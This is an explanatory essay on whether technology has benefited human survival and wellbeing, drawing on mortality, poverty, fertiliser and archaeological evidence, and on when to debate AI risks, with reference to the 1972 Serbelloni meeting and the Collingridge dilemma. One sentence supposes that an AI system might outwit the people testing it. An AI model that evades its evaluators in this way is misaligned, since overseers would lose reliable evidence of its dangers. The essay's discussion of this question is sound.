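# Has technology been good for human survival and wellbeing, and is it too early to debate its risks before advanced AI exists?

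## What the two questions ask

Technology in the broad sense includes tools, machines, medicines and the methods for making and using them. Historians, economists and philosophers have long argued over whether it has, on balance, been good for human survival and wellbeing. People also disagree about when to discuss a technology's dangers. Some think a society should do this before anyone has built the technology, while others think it should wait until there is a working system to examine. Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do intellectual work, is the main case in the argument over timing because its researchers forecast both large benefits and grave dangers decades before they had machines capable of either.

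Whether technology has been good for people and whether it is too early to debate AI's risks are separate questions, and each combination of answers has at least a plausible defender. People often run the two together, as if those who trust technology would wait and those who distrust it would sound the alarm, partly because some prominent figures took a side in both. In *Progress and Its Sustainability*, a set of web pages he began in 1995, the computer scientist John McCarthy defended technology as the main cause of human progress. More than twenty years earlier, he had called it "too early to speculate" about AI's effects on society, as Powell (2023) recounts in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*.

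### The four combinations

Powell writes about a meeting in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, where ten men, most of them AI researchers, discussed the social implications of their work. McCarthy, who attended, represents the view that technology is good and that debate about AI's risks can come late. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who organised the meeting, also thought well of technology, calling reason, knowledge and the technological extension of human powers "on balance, forces for good". But he wanted the debate early. He proposed a two-year study of the subject, tried to convene further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and later suggested an undergraduate course. The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar position in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He expected great benefits from nuclear energy, automation and climate control, and warned that without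 governance they could bring global conflict, but did not want to restrain progress itself.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, joined early debate to a much darker view of his own field. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* condemned AI researchers for failing to question their effect on humanity, at a time when no machine came near human intelligence. (His target was computing and the people who did it. He was a critic of one technology, and had not drawn up accounts for all of them.)

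Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, comes close to both doubting technology and wanting to debate its risks later. He wrote the essay on "criti-hype", or criticism that feeds on the hype around its target, that Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* refers to. A commentary on the site of the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) in Colorado summarises his complaint: academics who denounce the harms of technology keep choosing to study "barely existing" technologies that are not yet hurting anybody. An essay in the journal Umbau, *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, applies the idea to AI, which it treats as dangerous mainly because of surveillance and data theft, not for the reasons in a much-reported open letter. Vinsel is a plausible defender of this combination rather than a declared one, since he objects to how critics spend their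 effort.

Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who argues that we can wait because technology has been good must also assume, at least, that the next technology will resemble earlier ones and that those turned out well without early warnings. If warnings and precautions produced part of the good record, that record is a reason to keep warning. Someone who thinks technology has done more harm than good may still consider it a waste to discuss machines that do not yet exist when so many existing ones need attention.

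People who favor technology also have a structural reason to care about its risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, presumes that innovation brings mostly benefits, but observes that people tend to anticipate the benefits, which are concrete, immediate and easy for private parties to capture, while the harms tend to be unforeseen, diffuse, delayed and collective. Buyers and sellers will pursue the benefits unprompted, but nobody in particular attends to the harms. This pattern also matters for the first question, since an assessment made early in a technology's life will tend to overstate its net benefit.

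### Net of what, and for whom

Net benefit means benefits minus harms, measured against a stated counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the thing being judged. The answer depends on which counterfactual is chosen: no technology at all, the same technology arriving more slowly, a different technology, or the same inventions in a different order, such as the filter before the furnace.

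Nuclear power shows how much depends on the choice. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor fire at roughly thirty-five deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. Against a world that simply did without that reactor, those deaths are a loss to set against the electricity. But the article also cites an estimate of 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. If reactors had replaced the American coal plants, and one of them had failed as badly as Chernobyl every single year, fewer people would have died on these figures. (The figures leave out long-lived waste and the diversion of nuclear material into weapons, which the article itself ranks as the most serious unresolved risks.)

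Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, accuse European Union policy of skipping this step. In their account, officials treat innovation as good regardless of its kind or the alternatives it forecloses, and they count the gross number of jobs a programme involves without subtracting those the same money would have created by other means. McCarthy instead compares material progress with stagnation, and argues that progress is much more likely to be safe. Stagnation is much easier to improve on than a better-chosen innovation, so McCarthy and his critics can both be right. Technology may be better than stagnation but worse than a wiser selection of technologies would be.

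Weighing a technology's gains against its harms also requires specifying whose gains and harms count. Gains to later generations do not cancel transition harm, the harm to those who live through a technological change. Powell retells an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, whose 1971 paper the Serbelloni group read. Horse-drawn buses led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people fell ill there. The assessment also depends on which places it includes. The historian David Edgerton (2008) argues that histories organised around invention draw on very few places, whereas a history of what people use covers the globe. An account of steam that stops at British factories leaves out most of the people who might have gained or lost by it.

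Whether technology has been good also depends on whether animals count. The historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg cites the insecticide DDT, an apparent boon that raised farm yields and killed disease-carrying pests but became a threat once it was widely used. Part of that threat was to wildlife, because such chemicals built up in living bodies, so someone who counts only human deaths will judge DDT differently from someone who also counts birds.

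"Survival" can mean personal survival, which is how long individuals live and how many die early, or the survival of humanity, which is whether the species and its civilisation continue. McCarthy appeals to personal survival when he challenges doubters to explain how parents were just as happy when half of their children died in childhood. He discusses the "menaces" to humanity's survival on a separate page, where he argues that people will probably avoid them. Suppose a technology lengthened every life but also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ending civilisation. Over a century that chance would compound to nearly one in ten (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), yet death rates would keep falling until the year civilisation ended. Long lives alone are therefore weak evidence that humanity is safe.

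Wellbeing involves more than either kind of survival. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, describes the effects of machines through three stories, about work, freedom and physical survival, each with its own heaven and hell. A society could plausibly do well in one and badly in another, for example if its people were healthy but closely surveilled. Combining the three into one verdict requires a value judgment about how much each one matters.

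### What counts as debate

Arguments about timing go wrong most often over the word "debate", which can blur the difference between deliberation (talk, research and planning) and binding action (laws, bans, standards and enforceable commitments). Binding action stops people from doing what they would otherwise do.

People often talk about technologies that do not yet exist. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives the example of ectogenesis, the gestation of human foetuses outside the body. No one has achieved it, but bioethicists already argue over whether it would end gender-based oppression or worsen other inequalities. Norbert Wiener's 1960 paper on the moral consequences of automation is another example. Planning takes more resources than talk because it requires staff and institutions. The scholar David Guston calls it anticipatory governance, which *The Sentience Readiness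 Index* (2026) explains as a society's capacity to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. The index is itself a form of planning, since it measures how prepared countries are for sentient AI, if it ever exists. Binding action can stop research. When the United States suspended funding for experiments meant to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, laboratories that depended on the money had to stop.

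The Serbelloni meeting shows that people can discuss risks at length and still put off acting on them. Over five days the group listed dangers that included a loss of control over systems too complex to understand, "aids for political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. They also sketched countermeasures, such as state monitoring of access to large databases. Then they signed a conclusion that called for no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell considers the "too early" argument disingenuous, and attributes it to worries about funding and to the researchers' own confident forecasts. Motives are hard to prove from an archive, but it is much clearer that the group speculated at length despite doubting that the time was ripe for it, and postponed only the measures that might have constrained them.

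The case against early legislation is separate from the case against early debate. The best-known difficulty with legislating early is that a law has to define what it forbids. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many different activities. Rules aimed at the name catch harmless work and miss harmful work, and researchers get around them, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. This is a serious objection to legislation but has less force against debate, although the article warns that debate at such a general level tends towards polarisation and quarrels over definitions. Opponents of early debate need other reasons, such as Vinsel's point that attention is scarce. Even if early debate is worthwhile, its defenders still have to show that a legislature should act on it.

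### The Collingridge dilemma

Discussions of when to control a technology usually refer to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In the passage that Genus and Stirling quote, Collingridge argues that people could control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The dilemma is that effects are hard to foresee before a technology is widely used (the information problem), while an entrenched technology is hard to change because investment, habit and political interest have grown up around it (the power problem).

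The motor car, which Collingridge studied, illustrates both. In 1905 an officer of Britain's motoring associations compiled material for a Royal Commission. *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), an extract published in Commercial Motor, gave dust as the main cause of feeling against the car. The officer was a motoring lobbyist, not a neutral witness to the public's grievances, but nobody in 1905 could have complained of the smog that sunlight makes from exhaust fumes, which Arie Haagen-Smit identified in Los Angeles only in the 1950s. By the early 1960s, more information about the car's harms was available. The British report *Traffic in Towns* counted 6,709 road deaths in 1962, including 761 children. It also predicted that car owners would soon be a majority of voters and that governments would be increasingly preoccupied with their wishes.

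Collingridge's dilemma differs from the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but it wouldn't reveal effects that nobody has seen yet. Some harms are easier to foresee than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine may do harm through a familiar mechanism. For example, a new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel gives off. Foreseeing a harm depends on understanding how it comes about, which people can understand much better or much worse than the device itself.

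The dilemma is about control, so it applies directly to binding action and only indirectly to debate. It gives no reason to avoid early debate, and research is one way to reduce the information problem. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless; he looked for choices that people could later correct.

### "Before advanced AI exists"

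AI develops gradually, although the phrase "before advanced AI exists" suggests a single date when it arrives. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that experts still dispute how to characterise advanced AI, and settle for machines that match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". That description leaves open how wide the range must be. A program may outdo every human at one task and fail at the next, so two people can disagree about whether the same machine counts as advanced AI. This is partly why it is disputed whether advanced AI exists now.

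Fisher and Severini also separate two disagreements that the phrase combines: whether such AI would transform society at all, and whether the transformation would help or harm. They treat the first as logically prior. A sceptic about transformation may want to postpone the debate because they expect no large change, while an optimist may want to postpone it because they expect the change to be good. Evidence that changed one person's mind might not change the other's.

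The Serbelloni group did not remark on how vague the idea of advanced AI is. Michie's questionnaire asked participants when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years, as if that were one event. Their joint conclusion put off action until machine intelligence had developed "to any significant degree", a condition too vague for anyone to say it had been met. Some of the harms they had in mind have appeared before human-level machines. Gregory's 1971 paper considered the prospect of a machine judge. Courts have since used algorithms to predict whether offenders will reoffend, though those algorithms are nowhere near a human judge in general intelligence. Powell adds that many of the feared harms arrived through neural networks, which the group had not considered.

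The proposal to wait until a system exists before debating its risks is clear only if its proponent specifies which system and which harm. Sentencing algorithms have existed for years, so the wait for those would already be over. If a machine can outwit the people testing it, the first system to provide evidence of the harm may also be the first one able to cause it.

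## The case that technology has kept people alive and made life better

John McCarthy wrote his web pages on progress for readers who feared that modern living standards could not last. He argued that they could, and that even a world of 15 billion people could live as Americans do. For hundreds of thousands of years, he wrote, improvements came so rarely that nobody could expect a series of them within one lifetime. Scientific progress became continual from about the seventeenth century. He thought the average person gained fastest around the end of the nineteenth century, when safe water, telephones, cars, electric lighting and home refrigerators arrived close together. He gave technology most of the credit, but also credited governments, universities, trade unions, political parties and advocacy groups.

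He called progress safer than stagnation because poverty kills people and because a society that holds back its own progress copes badly with the emergencies it will inevitably face. Both reasons count against halting technology altogether, but a country can give up a single product, such as leaded petrol, and still get richer.

McCarthy claimed that technology has reduced acute unhappiness, not that it makes everyone happy. His main evidence was that fewer children die. He also noted that most migrants move towards places that are progressing. Because moving is hard, where people go is better evidence of what they want than the opinions they express. But migrants may be looking for wages, safety or an honest government, so it is difficult to tell how much the technology matters.

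In 1973, while writing a book about what good things technology should do next, McCarthy took the view that the main problem was coming up with inventions, rather than scrutinising them and suppressing the harmful ones. His later writing doesn't support such a sharp contrast. On a companion page, *What Futures Shall We Make?*, he warned that it is easier to make things worse than better, and advised readers to consider the virtues of the present before changing it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to scrutinise inventions. He also thought many environmental and safety regulations had been worthwhile, although he suspected most had achieved very little for their cost.

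Some of McCarthy's pages are out of date. He called it controversial whether carbon dioxide was warming the planet, and in 2003 he doubted that batteries would ever be good enough for cars. Neither mistake affects his historical claim, which depends on the record of deaths and incomes.

### The long-run record

In 1800, more than two in five newborns died before the age of five, according to Parrou and Kraus's *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (2026). McCarthy's "half" is close to the truth, especially as some older children died too. The share fell to nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) gives the 2024 rate as 37.4 deaths per 1,000 live births, or 4.9 million deaths, which implies about 131 million births. With that many births, about 12 million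 children would die each year at the 1990 rate, and more than 50 million at the 1800 rate.

Poor countries shared in the gains. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest child mortality rate of any region, at 71.6 deaths per 1,000 births, but that is lower than the world average in 1990. In 2000, 41 countries had rates above 100 per 1,000. By 2024, WHO counted three: Niger, Nigeria and Somalia. The estimates are least reliable where death rates are highest. In UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the twenty countries with the highest rates account for 44 per cent of the deaths but only 11 per cent of the data points. Even a large error there could not explain away the overall fall in child mortality from two in five to one in 27.

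Life expectancy also rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), which reproduces UN figures. Fewer deaths among small children explain only part of the increase. If nearly one in four children died very young in 1950, the others must have lived to about 60 on average to produce an overall figure of 46. The same calculation for today gives about 77, so people who survive early childhood also live about 17 years longer than they did then. Life expectancy fell to 70.9 years during the COVID-19 pandemic and was back at 73.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations (2024). The quick recovery fits McCarthy's claim about emergencies, although death rates also fell back after epidemics in much poorer centuries.

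The UN series also shows an earlier, steeper drop of about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960. The cause was mostly the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions of people died. No official body publishes a long series of famine deaths, so the evidence comes from historians' tallies, such as Alex de Waal's in *Mass Starvation* (2017). Famine killed more than ten million people in several of the decades between the 1870s and the 1960s. It has not done so in any decade since, even though the world's population has more than doubled. Higher yields and faster transport made it easier to feed people, but de Waal gives most of the credit to politics, because governments and armies cause most modern famines. The Chinese famine supports his view, since the government kept exporting grain while peasants starved.

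The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. The Bank's *Poverty* puts their number at around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that about 60 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950, compared with about 10 per cent now. The early figures are uncertain, because few countries ran household surveys then and Mahler has to extrapolate from national economic growth. On these figures, the number of people living above the line rose from roughly one billion in 1950 to about 7.5 billion today.

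Progress on nearly all these measures has slowed. Between 2000 and 2015 the child death rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year, fast enough to halve it in about 18 years. Since 2015 it has fallen by 1.5 per cent a year, according to UNICEF, and at that rate halving it would take about 46 years. The share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity and Planet Report 2026* (2026), and Mahler projects that it will reach 15 per cent by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

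A UN index of "acute" poverty, which covers housing, sanitation, electricity, cooking fuel, food and education, has also risen for the first time since it began in 2010. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports an increase of 51.5 million people, to 1.2 billion. The increase is weaker evidence of worsening poverty than it appears, because population growth produced much of it and only 13 of the 108 countries had new data. Over the past 15 years, 33 countries have halved the share of their people who are poor by this measure.

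### How many people synthetic fertiliser feeds

A falling death rate does not show what would have happened without a particular technology. Researchers have estimated this in only a few cases, one of which is synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Crops need nitrogen, but most plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to combine this gas with hydrogen to make ammonia, which plants can use. Carl Bosch then developed the method on an industrial scale. Before this, farmers depended on manure, on crops such as peas and beans that fix nitrogen in the soil, and on limited deposits of guano and saltpetre.

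*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) gives the most widely quoted estimate, that the Haber–Bosch process fed 48 per cent of humanity in 2008. It estimates that a hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and assumes that without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. Those figures roughly reproduce the 48 per cent estimate. Without the extra nitrogen, a hectare would have supported 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28 people, or 53 per cent of 4.3, which leaves 47 per cent fed by the fertiliser.

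INED's *All countries*, a table of UN figures from the French demographic institute, gives the present population as 8.30 billion. If the 2008 share still holds, then

0.48 × 8.30 billion ≈ 4.0 billion people

eat food that farmers could not have grown without synthetic nitrogen. Newer figures are similar. Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli, whose research appears in Carnegie Science's *Toward net zero emissions nitrogen fertilizers*, arrive at nearly 4 billion, and Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* gives 3.8 billion. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that published estimates mostly fall between 40 and 50 per cent, which would be 3.3 to 4.2 billion people today.

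That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every such estimate depends on an assumption about how farming would have developed without the fertiliser, which nobody can observe. If other improvements had raised productivity by 50 per cent instead of 20, a hectare would have supported 2.85 people without the fertiliser. The fertiliser's share would then drop to 34 per cent, and the number of people it supports to 2.8 billion. That is still an enormous number, but changing this one assumption lowers the estimate by more than a billion.

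Most of the four billion would never have existed without Haber and Bosch, so the figure is not the number of people who would have died. With less food, the population would have grown more slowly over generations, through some unknown mixture of earlier deaths, later marriages and fewer births. If fertiliser vanished tomorrow, the effect would be very different, because the people who depend on it are already alive. The figure therefore measures how many people there are, and is little evidence of how much fertiliser improved each person's chance of survival. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether it is good to add people to the world.

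Without Haber–Bosch, people would also have adapted. Farmers used about 100 million tonnes of Haber–Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen reached people in their food. The rest went into the environment or into livestock, and Erisman notes that Europeans and North Americans eat so much meat and dairy that their nitrogen use is a luxury. With less fertiliser, they could have wasted less nitrogen and eaten more plants before anyone had to go hungry. Other sources of nitrogen were limited, though. According to Our World in Data, peas and beans in late nineteenth-century Western Europe typically yielded less than half as much as staple crops, and manure only recycles nitrogen that is already on the farm. Other chemists were also working on the problem, and a process using electric arcs was in commercial use before Haber's. It used far more energy, but without Haber, synthetic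 fertiliser may have been expensive or come later, rather than never existing.

Fertiliser's contribution is also hard to isolate because it works together with improved seeds, irrigation and machinery. Removing any one of these would shrink the harvest, so an analyst could credit each with feeding a large share of humanity, and the shares would add up to more than everyone alive. The same problem affects the estimate of deaths. Erisman and his co-authors link the nitrogen that the process supplied for explosives to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars, but armies would have fought some of those wars with other explosives, or with none. The co-authors consider it questionable how far the consequences of the process have been beneficial on balance.

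### What caused the fall in deaths

Over the last two centuries, people invented new techniques while incomes rose and governments became more capable, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in life expectancy came from technology. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) credits immunisation, health services, newborn care and nutrition support for the decline in child deaths since 1990. Each of these combines a technique with an organisation that delivers it. Vaccination, for example, requires refrigerators, nurses and the money to pay for them.

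In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston separated the effect of income on life expectancy from the effects of other factors. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in each period, and extra income made the most difference to the poorest countries. But the whole curve also moved upwards over time, so a country in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than one with the same real income in the 1930s. Preston calculated that rising incomes accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain in world life expectancy between those two decades, and the upward shift accounted for the rest.

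That shift is what remains after subtracting income, so it includes the antibiotics, new vaccines and malaria spraying of those years, but also foreign aid, better schooling and more competent health ministries. The share that Preston gave to income also contains some technology, because better machines and seeds are a large part of why incomes grow. His result is good evidence that countries did not get longer lives just by becoming richer, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the remainder came from techniques and how much from institutions.

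Thomas McKeown, a British professor of social medicine, doubted that medical techniques had done much to reduce mortality. In *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976), he pointed out that deaths from tuberculosis in England and Wales had been falling for about a century before doctors there had streptomycin, the first effective drug against it, in 1947. He argued that sanitation could explain little beyond the decline in diseases carried by water and food, and concluded by elimination that most of the fall in mortality came from better nutrition. That conclusion depends on his having considered every plausible cause. The historian Simon Szreter replied that McKeown had little direct evidence about diet and had underrated what local governments achieved with water, sewers and housing. Even if McKeown was right, his argument weakens the case for medicine more than the case for technology as a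 whole, since Victorians ate better partly because of railways, steamships and farm machinery.

Clean water allows a more direct test because American cities began to filter and chlorinate their supplies in different years. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller followed 13 cities from 1900 to 1936 and compared changes in death rates in cities that cleaned their water with changes over the same years in cities that had not yet done so. They estimated that clean water reduced total mortality by about 13 per cent, infant mortality by 46 per cent and child mortality by 50 per cent. That would account for nearly half of the total fall in deaths in those cities and three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths. The comparison is sound as long as cities did not tend to make other improvements at the same time.

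Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees reached a very different conclusion in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022). They extended the comparison to 25 cities and to 1940, and added sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk. They found that none of these measures contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. Filtration reduced infant deaths by roughly a tenth, rather than nearly half. They traced part of the difference to errors in the earlier data.

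Both teams agree that filtration prevented typhoid. But typhoid caused only a few per cent of urban deaths in 1900, so Cutler and Miller's result can only be right if clean water also prevented a great many deaths from other causes, and the reanalysis did not find those. The smaller estimate is safer to use because it comes from a larger sample and corrected data. It removes one of the best-measured examples of a single technology transforming survival, but it does not show that technology mattered little overall.

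If cleaner water did not bring down urban death rates, the possible causes include higher incomes, smaller families and the discovery that germs cause disease, which led parents to boil milk and wash their hands. McCarthy's claim that progress was mainly due to technology is hard to refute if "technology" includes methods such as handwashing, because almost every explanation other than income and government then supports it. The claim is more specific if the word covers only devices and drugs, but the evidence for that version is mixed.

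The strongest reason to think technology is indispensable is that, before modern techniques, neither wealth nor power could protect children from early death. Queen Anne of Great Britain, who died in 1714, had about seventeen pregnancies, and none of her children reached adulthood. No government in 1800, however honest or well funded, could have reduced child mortality to one in 27, because nobody knew how. Many poor countries are now close to that rate.

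Knowing how is not enough, though. The same vaccines and antibiotics exist everywhere, but UNICEF reports that a child in the country with the highest death rate is 57 times as likely to die before five as a child in the country with the lowest. Fragile and conflict-affected countries have a quarter of the world's births and half of its deaths among small children. Nor did medicine get worse after 2015, when progress slowed. Development aid for health fell by just under 27 per cent in 2025, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *UN* (2026). Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that child deaths would rise that year, to 4.8 million, despite the existence of tools that could prevent the vast majority of them. (The foundation's figures run lower than the UN's, which is why 4.8 million counts as a rise.)

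Poverty follows a similar pattern. The World Bank attributes most of the decline since 1990 to economic growth in East and South Asia. Growth draws on technology that poor countries could often copy from rich ones, but not all of them managed to. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption. Technology seems to set a limit on how well a society can do, while money and government determine how close it gets to that limit. If so, their effects depend on each other, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gain belongs to technology.

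### The Green Revolution and the cost of delay

*Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Douglas Gollin, Casper Hansen and Asger Wingender, examines what the world would have lost if the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through poor countries from the 1960s, had arrived later. Breeders produced improved wheat and rice early, but improved varieties of crops such as cassava and sorghum came much later. A country's gains therefore depended heavily on what its farmers already grew, which had little to do with how well it was governed in 1965. The paper uses these differences in timing to separate the effect of the seeds from that of better policy.

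They found that the new varieties raised yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, with further gains as farmers moved land and labour to the improved crops. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per head in the developing world would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010, and the loss over the whole 45 years would have totalled $83 trillion, or about one year of the world's output. These income losses come from a model that applies the measured effects to a hypothetical delay, so they are less certain than the yield figures. But they support McCarthy's view, for which his own pages offer little evidence, that delay can be very expensive and that the poor can bear most of the cost.

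A ten-year delay would also have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010, because higher yields raised incomes and families with higher incomes had fewer children. The fertiliser calculation assumes instead that more food means more people. Both can be true, since food limits how large a population can grow while income affects how many children parents want. But the contrast is a further reason not to treat the four billion as a count of lives saved.

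Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, matched the spread of modern crop varieties to the records of about 600,000 births in 37 developing countries. They estimated that the varieties reduced infant deaths by 2.4 to 5.3 per 100 births, from a starting level of 18, with larger effects in poor households.

Technology was only partly responsible for these gains. The American foundations Rockefeller and Ford paid for much of the early breeding, and governments subsidised irrigation and fertiliser. The new wheat and rice yielded far more than the old only when farmers gave them plenty of water and fertiliser. The income figures also leave out the groundwater that farmers used up and the harm that pesticides did to the people who sprayed them.

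## The case that the balance is negative or unproven

There are four objections to the claim that technology has been good on balance. The first is transition harm: the adoption of farming and the growth of factory industry may have been bad for the people who lived through them, even though their descendants gained. High-yielding seeds, a smaller change, raised incomes and saved infants within the lifetimes of the farmers who first planted them. The second objection is that people in rich countries hardly report being happier than their grandparents did. The third is that the usual figures leave out farmed animals, pollution, climate damage and industrial war. The fourth is that defenders of progress choose the measures that suit them. Each objection has its own evidence, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

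### Generations that lost

People in the Middle East began farming about 12,000 years ago. Since the 1980s, most specialists in ancient skeletons have thought farming made people less healthy. Much of their evidence is adult height, because children who eat badly or are often ill become shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, early farming made famine more likely and narrowed people's diets, while permanent settlements exposed them to more infections.

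Height also depends on ancestry, and the farmers who migrated into Europe differed genetically from the foragers already there. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Adjusting more fully for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Height then took 6,000 years, or about 240 generations, to recover, according to *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe.

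The best reply comes from a much larger sample. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In several regions people had been getting smaller before they farmed, so farming cannot have caused the whole decline. In China and the Levant, where people domesticated plants themselves and went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years, body size stayed fairly stable. In central and northern Europe height rose, at about the time natural selection was spreading the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Farming seems to have done less harm where people adopted it slowly and could combine it with hunting and gathering.

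Ancient DNA gives firmer evidence that disease increased. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (Sikora, Canteri and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for traces of microbes in the remains of 1,313 people. The earliest diseases from animals it detected date from about 6,500 years ago, and detections peaked about 5,000 years ago. This was thousands of years after the first farms, which suggests that large herds of livestock, and later migrating herders, contributed more to the increase than growing crops did. The method misses some diseases, including tuberculosis, which usually leaves too little DNA in teeth and bones.

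James Wood and colleagues argued in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that bones can also mislead because disease takes time to damage them. A damaged skeleton therefore belonged to someone who survived the illness for a while. A frail child who died within days left clean bones. More damage in a farming cemetery might mean that more sick people were surviving.

*Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) uses deaths that anthropologists recorded among living groups, because skeletons are an uncertain guide to survival. Life expectancy at birth in five hunter-gatherer societies ranged from 21 to 37 years. On average, 57 per cent of children reached 15, and those who did could expect to live to about 53. The most common age of death for adults, across the foragers and small-scale farmers with good data, was about 72. In the hunter-gatherer groups, at most a quarter of adult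 deaths came that late, although people sometimes quote 72 as the normal hunter-gatherer lifespan.

The comparison with Sweden in the 1750s weakens the optimist's case most. Swedish life expectancy at birth was 34, within the range for the hunter-gatherers, and Gurven and Kaplan found that after about age 30, Swedes could expect to live about as many more years as people in most of the other groups. Over ten thousand years, ploughs, metals, ships and writing had allowed the world to support far more people without making their lives noticeably longer. On this evidence, the gains in survival that McCarthy celebrated came in roughly the last 250 years.

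That conclusion assumes that recent foragers resemble ancient ones, who may have lived better or worse. Outsiders had brought new diseases to many of the recent groups, which would make forager life look worse than it was. But *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* suggests that the Hiwi of Venezuela, who had high rates of violence and adult death, may represent the Palaeolithic better than the more peaceful groups do. If so, eighteenth-century Sweden was already an improvement on Palaeolithic life.

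Within living memory, about 40 per cent of the Ache of Paraguay died less than a decade after contact with outsiders, who brought catastrophic diseases. Among those who later settled, death rates in late childhood and adulthood were only a quarter to a third of the level before contact, mainly because there were fewer killings and forest accidents, though medical care also helped. The average Ache person eventually gained, but the people who had died did not share in that gain.

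Industrial Britain's losses were briefer. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. In *Is There Still Life in the Pessimist Case?*, Joel Mokyr looked at consumption instead, because wage records have gaps. He worked out how purchases of goods such as tea and sugar tracked living standards after 1855, then used that relationship to estimate living standards back to 1790. He could not rule out that workers had gained little or nothing by 1850.

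Evidence from heights supports the same conclusion, though less securely. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found in *Height, Health and History* (1990) that army recruits born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz later objected that recruits were volunteers. If better civilian wages drew tall, healthy men away from the army, the average height of recruits could fall while the population grew taller.

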